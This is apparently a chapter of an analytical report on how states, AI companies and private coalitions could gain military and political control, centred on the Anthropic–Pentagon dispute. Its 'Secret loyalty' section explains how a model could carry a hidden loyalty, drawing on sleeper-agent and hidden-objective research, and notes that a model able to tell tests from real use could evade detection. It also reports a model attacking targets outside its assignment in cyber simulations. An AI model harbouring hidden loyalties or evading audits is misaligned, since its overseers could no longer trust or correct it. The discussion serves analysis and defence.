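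A ruler would also have to build the force before he could rely on it. That would take years, and he would need legislators to approve the money, engineers to test the machines and officers to let the machines replace them. An elected president could get this help from people who thought they were serving a lawful government. An outsider would have to pay, deceive or frighten them, and any of them could warn the government he wanted to replace.

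## Access to military, government and infrastructure systems

An outsider whom hardly anyone sees as the rightful ruler may still control something the state can't work without. His company might write the army's software or own the satellites that carry its messages. He might also break into someone else's system. These positions give very different kinds of power, and some are much easier to take away than others.

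| Kind of access | What it allows | How long it lasts | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal command | Giving orders that soldiers and officials have a duty to obey | Until the holder leaves office or loses the power | Voters, legislatures, courts, superiors |
| Supply under contract | Setting terms of use, refusing to sell, shaping the product | Until the contract ends or the customer finds a substitute | Usually either side |
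| Ownership of infrastructure | Choosing whom to serve and where | While customers lack an alternative and the state respects the property | The state, through licences, courts or seizure |
| Intrusion | Reading, altering or disabling a system without permission | Until the defenders find it and shut it out | Whoever runs the system |

Legal authority gives the broadest access to these systems, and those who hold it can sometimes extend that access to an outsider. The US Treasury's payment system pays out more than $5 trillion a year. In early 2025 the treasury secretary gave Elon Musk's cost-cutting team access to it because Musk was working for the president. A senior career official who had resisted the request left the department. About a week later, on 8 February, a federal judge temporarily blocked the team's access, and courts later restored some of it.

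Even a president can lose legal command in a day. Eleven days after Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, parliament impeached him, and his powers passed to the prime minister that evening. The transfer worked because soldiers and officials accepted it, whereas machines built to obey only Yoon would have kept following his orders.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best test so far of a supplier's power over a military is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The facts up to February 2026 come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The department cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months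 of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The rules already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

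Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon answered that the armed forces decide, within the law, how to use what they buy, and that no vendor should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, was still making this case in November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC interview in which he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, the work many defence contractors do. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

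Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, thinks Congress should set the limits, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he opposes the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic but doesn't want Americans' privacy to depend on private contract talks.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make the company provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's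 products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had normally reserved this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. According to Mondaq, Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation became final to say they were "very close here" on a contract.

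Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery. Before the ruling, the government conceded that Anthropic had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin struck down the first designation and the wider boycott. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

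The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The laws' wording helps explain the different results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in this case covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. The decision depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious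 intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

The majority's evidence was fairly thin. According to Steptoe, the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government cited repeatedly in California, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority's general point is sound, because whoever trains a model influences what it will refuse to do, even if they never change it afterwards.

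Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider boycott is illegal. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

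### Who needed whom

The Pentagon found it harder to leave Anthropic than its public statements suggested. Hegseth set a six-month deadline for the change, and the next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The US armed forces used Claude in the war. Palantir, a data company, had built Claude into Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. The Pentagon announced on 5 October, more than a month after the deadline, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and play".

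So for seven months the Pentagon relied, in wartime, on a supplier it had officially called a threat to national security. But it had alternatives. Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful uses" for classified work in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which it said included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google also signed a contract. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said that models from these companies, along with freely available ones, had replaced Claude without harming operations, according to Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026). Sankar has an interest in saying so, because Palantir runs Maven and sells it to the Pentagon.

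Anthropic says the ban cost it billions of dollars in business, though it still sold a record amount of shares in November. The government didn't cut all ties with Anthropic. Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon's October announcement, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

The dispute is weak evidence of what a hostile supplier could do, because Anthropic never tried to withdraw Claude during the war and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A sudden withdrawal would have done more damage than a seven-month handover. But a supplier in Anthropic's position could at most have caused a delay, since its power to refuse the Pentagon gave it no way to command soldiers. Its refusal would have had much more effect if every other leading company had insisted on the same limits.

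### Starlink in Ukraine

The owner of infrastructure can act without waiting for a contract to end. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Two days later, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help, and his company SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service there the same day. Ukraine's army soon depended on Starlink to direct artillery and drones.

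That September Musk, a private citizen, blocked a Ukrainian drone-boat attack on the Russian fleet by refusing to extend coverage to Crimea, because he feared a major escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine that month, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops lost contact with each other. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

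A company that controls coverage can also use it to hurt only one side. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX limited service in the country to registered terminals. This cut off many Russian units, which had been using smuggled ones.

But Musk's power had limits. He couldn't give orders to Ukrainian troops, and Ukraine still attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with drone boats in October 2022. The Pentagon also signed a contract for Ukraine's Starlink service in 2023, and Poland has paid about $50 million a year towards it.

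Unlike Ukraine, the United States has authority over SpaceX. The company needs American licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, and it earns billions of dollars from American government contracts. In June 2025, after Trump threatened those contracts, Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station, but he took it back within hours. NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to carry them, so each side could have hurt the other badly.

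### Secret loyalty in supplied systems

Anthropic told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. A more dangerous supplier would agree to everything and deliver a system with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent owner. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk of this, especially once AI systems have replaced many of their employees. In its scenario, a chief executive tells an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and no other person has to know. Those models build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which eventually control military machines. The loyalty would also spread widely, because a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

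This would avoid most of the limits on a contractor's power. The customer would have no reason to cancel the contract, and the supplier could wait years until the machines were in important positions. The argument depends on armies giving AI control of weapons and on AI doing most of the work of building AI. Neither has happened yet.

A behaviour planted in a model can stay hidden. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple check of the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. But they had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. Someone trying to hide a loyalty in a model would probably test it against known checks first.

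In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data, failed. A defence ministry that buys a finished model without its training data would be closer to the fourth team's position. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some kinds of machine-learning model can contain hidden behaviour that no practical test would find.

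More testing is not enough by itself to find a secret loyalty in an AI model. If the loyalty shows in one situation in a million, testers who try a million random situations still have a 37% chance of missing it, because (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 is about 0.37. If it shows only during a real coup, and the model can tell a test from a real coup, no number of tests will reveal it.

Forethought therefore recommends that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, and that companies adopt security measures that even senior executives can't bypass. Buying from several suppliers would also limit how many of an army's machines one executive could control. But the Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to its rivals did little to guard against secret loyalties. The government admits that the rivals' models are just as hard to inspect, and a supplier hiding a secret loyalty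 in its model would have accepted "all lawful uses" without complaint.

### Breaking in

An actor can break into computer systems without anyone's consent, and AI is quickly getting better at doing this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. In September the institute reported on simulations involving a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The results reflect both the model's tendency to attack targets outside its assignment and its ability to do so. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

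On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. This level covers models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI assessed the model itself and gave only a small group of testers access to its full capabilities.

These results are weaker evidence about a government's most sensitive networks. The institute noted that its April simulation had no active defenders, who might have noticed the attack and responded. Defenders can also use the models. Michael, who wanted Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, told CNBC in May that the government was handling Mythos separately because it was so good at finding and fixing weaknesses.

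Holding a system is harder than getting into it. An intruder who gives orders or shuts things down reveals his presence to the defenders. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. Hidden access can last much longer. American agencies said in 2024 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. As far as anyone has reported, they hadn't used it to cause damage.

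Even a few hours of disruption might help a coup. An intruder who cut the army's communications could keep commanders loyal to the government from coordinating. But he would also make it harder for wavering officers to hear that the coup was winning, and he would still need his own troops. Forethought describes a more serious case, where an attacker takes control of autonomous weapons that the army has already deployed. That would give him an armed force, but he would have to keep it fuelled, armed and repaired while the people who normally did those jobs tried to stop him.

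### What AI companies depend on

AI companies, too, rely on systems that other people control, and Akimitsu shows how unevenly this dependence is spread. Dividing 10,000 by a market's concentration score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| What the company needs | Concentration score | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
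| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Within hours or days |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 | Within months |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | Within months |
| Gallium | About 9,800 (by country) | 1.0 | When stockpiles run out |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 | Over years |

The last column is my rough estimate. Losing the most concentrated inputs mostly takes the longest to do harm, because chips that a company already has keep working. A Dutch refusal to export new chip-printing machines would not affect a coup that lasted a week, but it could be very damaging to a ruler who needed to replace and expand his computers for decades.

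For leading AI models, the equivalent number is nearly nine, which helps explain why the Pentagon could replace Claude. Akimitsu points out that public debate focuses on this layer, although it is the least concentrated one he measures. His scores are based on market shares, which don't show how easily a buyer can switch. A company with billions of dollars' worth of equipment in one cloud provider's buildings can't move to another in a week, even if seven providers are competing for its business.

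A hosting company can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice, and the site was offline for roughly a month. An AI company would probably find it harder to move than Parler did, because few other providers would have enough suitable chips to spare. If it built its own data centres, it would no longer need a host, but it would still depend on the electricity grid. A large AI data centre can use as much power as a city, and diesel generators could keep it running only with regular fuel deliveries.

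Governments control much of the AI supply chain through licences. American companies need permission to export advanced AI chips to many countries, so an AI company can't escape its own government just by moving its computers abroad. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines to sell one to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the government had not renewed the licence after pressure from the United States. The company never shipped the machine. Governments can also restrict who uses a finished model, even when a private company owns it. Headlines in TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* report that in 2026 Anthropic blocked access to two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under US government orders, and that Fable 5 later returned.

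## How states, AI companies and private coalitions compare

A government can forbid an AI company to export its model, and a company can refuse to build the model a government wants. How close either is to political and military control depends on what it has besides AI. The table below compares six kinds of actor. The US executive is the president and the departments he directs, and the Chinese party-state is the Communist Party and the government it runs. A military faction is a group of officers who control some units but not the whole army. An AI company, such as Anthropic, sells little besides AI. A diversified technology group has one controlling owner and also makes other products, such as robots or satellites. In a private coalition, an AI company, a robot maker, a satellite operator and some rich investors form an alliance but stay independent.

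In the table, an actor "owns" what it already possesses and "commands" what the law requires others to provide. It "must buy" what someone could refuse to sell, and "lacks" what it can't lawfully get on the scale it would need.

| Asset | US executive | Chinese party-state | Military faction | AI company | Diversified technology group | Private coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Must buy | Commands, but is short of chips | Must buy | Owns | Owns | Owns, through one member |
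| Enforcement apparatus | Commands | Commands | Commands its own units until it mutinies | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks |
| Robots and factories | Owns weapons, must buy more | Owns some, commands the rest | Owns a few weapons, must buy more | Must buy | Owns | Owns, through one member |
| Money | Commands, if Congress agrees | Commands | Lacks | Owns | Owns | Owns |
| Legitimacy | Owns, within the law | Owns, to an uncertain degree | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks |
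| Critical systems | Owns some, commands others | Owns some, commands the rest | Commands some military ones | Lacks, though it supplies software | Owns some | Owns some, through members |

### The contested cells

The US executive is shorter of AI capability than of any other asset. Federal agencies have supercomputers and good scientists, but none has built a model as capable as those of the leading companies. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the federal government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. The executive's quickest way to get this capability is to contract with an AI company, and several are competing for such contracts.

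The president has less control over money than the table suggests. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November 2026 that government funding would run out after 11 December. Some Democrats, whose party had just won the midterm elections, wanted to withhold their votes unless the next funding bill restricted spending on the Iran war. A president who wanted a robot guard would have to pay for it within a budget that Congress had approved, or break the law.

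The president also cannot get weapons simply by ordering them. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cites an April 2026 analysis that found the United States may have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions against Iran. Defense Secretary Hegseth testified that replacing what the campaign used could take "months to years".

Private firms own most of America's power grid, telephone networks and cloud computing, so the executive branch has to control them through their owners. A 1934 law lets the president take over communications facilities in wartime and some emergencies, but no law gives equally clear authority over data centres.

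A military faction lawfully commands its units only until it disobeys its superiors. After that, its soldiers have no duty to obey it, and other officers decide whether to join. The faction lacks legitimacy more than anything else, and the quickest way to gain it is usually to install a civilian with some claim to office. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, for example, it made the head of the constitutional court interim president.

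The faction may have less trouble getting AI. It could use freely available models, or models already installed on military servers, unless their suppliers had trained them to refuse.

An AI company most lacks a force that can make people obey it. It could try to build one from robots, but the quickest way to get one is to work for someone who already commands soldiers, most likely a head of state. That person would then have both the soldiers and the AI, and the company would be a supplier. A private coalition also lacks such a force and could get one by recruiting a general or a senior politician.

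### How Washington can pressure an AI company

Procurement is the mildest way for a state to put pressure on an AI company. In January 2026 Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). A company that doesn't need the business can refuse such terms, as Anthropic did.

A company can't escape the Defense Production Act by giving up government work. Congress passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, and the government routinely uses this power. The act may also let him force a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on conditions he sets. Rozenshtein, a law professor, reports that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

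How far the act reaches depends on what the government demands. The government could easily justify demanding priority access to a model that the company already sells. If it demanded the same model without the company's limits on its use, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. The company could argue that this would be a new product, because it offers nobody an unrestricted service. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favours the government here.

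An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2016 a New York judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though the government relied on a weaker law in that case. Forced retraining might also violate the company's free speech rights. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quotes Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer, as saying that no government had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe.

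Refusing an order under the act can be a crime, so a company would probably obey under protest and ask a court to intervene. The court might do so within days, but that could be too late in a fast-moving crisis. Rozenshtein adds that a credible threat of an order may be enough to change a company's behaviour. The threat against Anthropic didn't change its behaviour, and Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week.

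The president also needs Congress to keep the act in force. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress then extended the act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a draft of the next stopgap law that contained another extension. The act has wide support, and CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* notes that a House committee approved a bill to revise it by 41 votes to 0.

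The US government can use export controls to hurt a company without having a contract with it or taking it to court. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia had to write off about $4.5 billion. These controls can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as exporting it. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so if the government put a leading model's weights (the numbers that training produces) under such controls, some of its developer's own staff might need licences to work on it.

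Nationalisation is the most drastic option, and the hardest legally. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president could claim emergency powers, as Truman did in his failed attempt to take over the steel mills, or ask Congress for a new law. The government would still have to pay fair compensation under the constitution. At its market value in November 2026, Anthropic would cost about $2 trillion, nearly two-fifths of a year's federal revenue.

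Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it might be better if advanced AI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, told his industry that it would invite nationalisation if it both took people's jobs and refused to help the military. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported both remarks in March 2026.

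Partial ownership is cheaper than full ownership. By November 2026 the US government held stakes in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control rather than rescues. In June President Trump said his team would look into giving the public a stake in AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest ones, payable in shares. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports the AI critic Gary Marcus's objection that foreigners would stop trusting companies that Washington partly owned.

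A large shareholding doesn't necessarily bring control. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Governments can also use informal pressure. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forum LessWrong, imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading company and asking to follow its progress. They issue no order, but the company knows what their superiors could do if it refused. The scene is invented, and the writer claims no expertise in law or government. Still, such pressure would need no vote in Congress and might leave little for a court to review.

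Companies can also put informal pressure on a president. In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government review during the 90 days before release. Buntz reports that Trump cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to object. The order he signed on 2 June asked for a review period of up to 30 days and left submission voluntary.

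### What the White House accord changed

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, each company promised four controls. It will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will also assess the monitoring, and an independent board committee will oversee the whole process.

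The accord is voluntary, and its text says only that the measures might become law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Congress is considering a bill with similar requirements, the FRONTIER Act. Some states have already gone further, such as Illinois, which requires safety audits.

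On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and write a report within 120 days. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The force met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to setting minimum standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

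These steps give the government little new power over the companies, because each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The accord may do more to limit chief executives, because outsiders will regularly examine how their companies control their models. An auditor might find a secret loyalty, though the accord doesn't mention that danger. But a board committee is a weak check on an owner who can replace the board. Zuckerberg, for instance, controls about 61% of the votes at Meta.

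The accord does not limit what the president may ask AI to do, so an executive takeover from within the government remains as feasible as before.

### China's levers

The Chinese party-state faces fewer legal obstacles. China's army belongs to the party, and a 2017 law requires companies and citizens to help the intelligence services. AI companies must pass a security assessment and register their chatbots before offering them to the public. Officials can also direct a company from inside. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its directors. No Chinese AI company could hope to beat the leadership in court the way Anthropic beat the US government.

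Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the Chinese Communist Party is clearly in charge, though its interests sometimes differ from those of the companies. He counts the stability of this relationship among China's advantages. But the companies can rely on that stability less than the party can. Officials stopped Ant Group's share sale with two days' notice, and entrepreneurs who fear such treatment may take fewer risks or move abroad.

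The party-state's scarcest asset is advanced chips. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. China can't end the shortage by giving orders to its own companies, because the best chip-making machines come from the Netherlands. It can improve its own chips and machines, which will take years, or buy foreign chips when its own government and the seller's both allow it. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for China, which suggests that they cared more about developing domestic suppliers than about getting chips quickly.

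A party-state is also an organisation, not a single ruler. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general. Xi Jinping could remove him, but a leader who keeps removing his generals presumably doubts their loyalty. Xi has to rely on his generals even though the party commands the army, and machines that obeyed only him would let him rely on them less.

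### The trouble with pooling assets

A private coalition can get most of what it lacks by recruiting members who already have it. But each new member wants a share of the gains, and some can demand much more than others.

Suppose a coalition needs an AI company, a robot maker and a general to succeed. The Shapley value, a standard formula in game theory, gives each party a share based on what it adds, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. Each of the three gets a third. Now suppose a second AI company would do just as well as the first. The four parties can join in 24 orders. Each AI company completes the coalition in only two of them, when it joins third and its rival joins last, so it gets 2/24, or about 8%. The general and the robot maker get 10/24 each, or about 42%.

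In late 2026 several companies have AI of similar strength, while few people command troops near a capital. The AI company would therefore have a weak bargaining position unless it pulled far ahead of its rivals. The formula also leaves out the use of force, so it overstates the bargaining position of everyone except the general.

Secrets are also harder to keep in a coalition with more members. If ten people in each of five firms know about a plan, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any month, the chance that all 50 keep quiet for six months is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a single firm with ten such people, the chance is about 55%. If AI did the work of eight of the ten people in each firm, only ten people across the coalition would know about the plan, and its chance would also rise to 55%. Real leaks aren't independent, because one frightened person may warn others, but AI would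 still help a coalition keep secrets.

Governments know how to exploit distrust among partners. The US Justice Department gives immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, so each member has a reason to confess before the others do. Prosecutors could offer a similar deal to members of a political plot. Even if the plot succeeded, a general in the coalition could keep everything for himself. An AI company in the coalition might protect itself by keeping the ability to switch off the coalition's machines, but the general would have good reason to refuse such machines.

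AI companies have struggled to cooperate even on lawful aims. When the Pentagon demanded wider use of AI, they failed to maintain a common position. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of agreeing to "pace" development. The government can protect partners it favours from such claims. In June 2026 Trump invoked a section of the Defense Production Act that allows voluntary agreements between weapons makers, and companies that follow these agreements have a defence against antitrust claims.

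Coalitions are easier to hold together if they include a state. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They expect companies to join because governments would pay more for approved products and could exclude outsiders from valuable markets. A private coalition cannot offer these incentives until it has gained control.

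### The firms that Elon Musk controls

A single owner can avoid much of the bargaining that a coalition requires. Elon Musk has the widest range of useful assets of any private individual. SpaceX owns rockets and most of the world's working satellites. In February 2026 it bought xAI, which makes the Grok models and had bought the social network X a year earlier. Tesla makes cars, batteries and a small number of humanoid robots.

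Musk owns only part of these companies. Before the merger he held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes, according to regulatory filings. The merger changed those figures but left him in control. Tesla is a separate public company, in which he held about 13% in 2025, or about 20% counting his share options. Its directors have a legal duty to all its shareholders, who could sue if he used Tesla's factories for his own purposes. In November 2025 shareholders approved a pay deal that could raise his stake to about 25% if Tesla meets very ambitious targets.

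Musk has AI, money, factories and some critical systems, but he has no enforcement apparatus and can't lawfully buy the weapons to create one. His robots are too few and too limited to replace soldiers. His companies also depend on companies and governments he doesn't control. xAI trains its models mainly on Nvidia's chips. Tesla has made about half its cars at its Shanghai plant in recent years, so the Chinese government could do Musk great damage.

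Winning an election is usually the shortest lawful route to controlling an enforcement apparatus, but Musk can't become US president because he was born in South Africa and the constitution requires the president to be a natural-born citizen. He would have to work through somebody eligible. His brief role in Trump's administration showed how much access such a partner can give him and how easily he can lose it.

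### Whether governments will control advanced AI

The LessWrong essay argues that states will take control of advanced AI once they understand its power. They control the territory where a company's staff and computers are, and national security officials will probably see the danger before most politicians do. The author thinks AI would have to advance very quickly for a company to escape a government determined to stop it.

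However, governments had mixed success in the essay's historical examples. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and missiles moderately, but largely failed to control cryptography. AI is like cryptography in that a thief can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives, and like nuclear weapons in that training and running the best models takes enormous facilities, in this case data centres, that a government can easily find. Control should therefore be easiest while the leading models need such data centres, and harder once others can match them with much less computing power.

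Segal thinks AI companies understand their technology better than the officials who regulate it, so a government might not see a breakthrough coming. He suggests that companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut weaker states off from models and computing power in a dispute over taxes. The argument that companies could dominate states is most convincing for small countries, which have no authority over the foreign companies that supply their AI, and much less convincing for the United States, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters and many of their data centres.

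States may be able to build advanced AI, despite claims that they can't. The $109 billion that American investors put into AI in 2024 was only about 2% of federal revenue, though private spending has grown a great deal since then. A government can also hire people who have the skills. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran America's main plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont supplied the expertise, and the government owned the plant and the plutonium. Keeping AI researchers who disliked the project would be harder, because they can resign.

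Some states also have nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a huge lead in AI would not let one state safely invade another that has them. He doubts that AI could find and destroy every hidden weapon, since nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand. If he is right, established nuclear powers are fairly safe from foreign conquest. Nuclear weapons protect a government much less from rivals at home, since it would be unlikely to use them on its own capital.

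Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine" that contradicts Fearon's view. It holds that whoever first builds superhuman AI can overpower everyone else, including their nuclear forces, and that other assets matter much less. The doctrine assumes the AI stays under its builders' control. They add that a state that won the race to build such an AI might still be unable to keep its own politics stable. Officials, soldiers and company executives could all try to take over the winning system.

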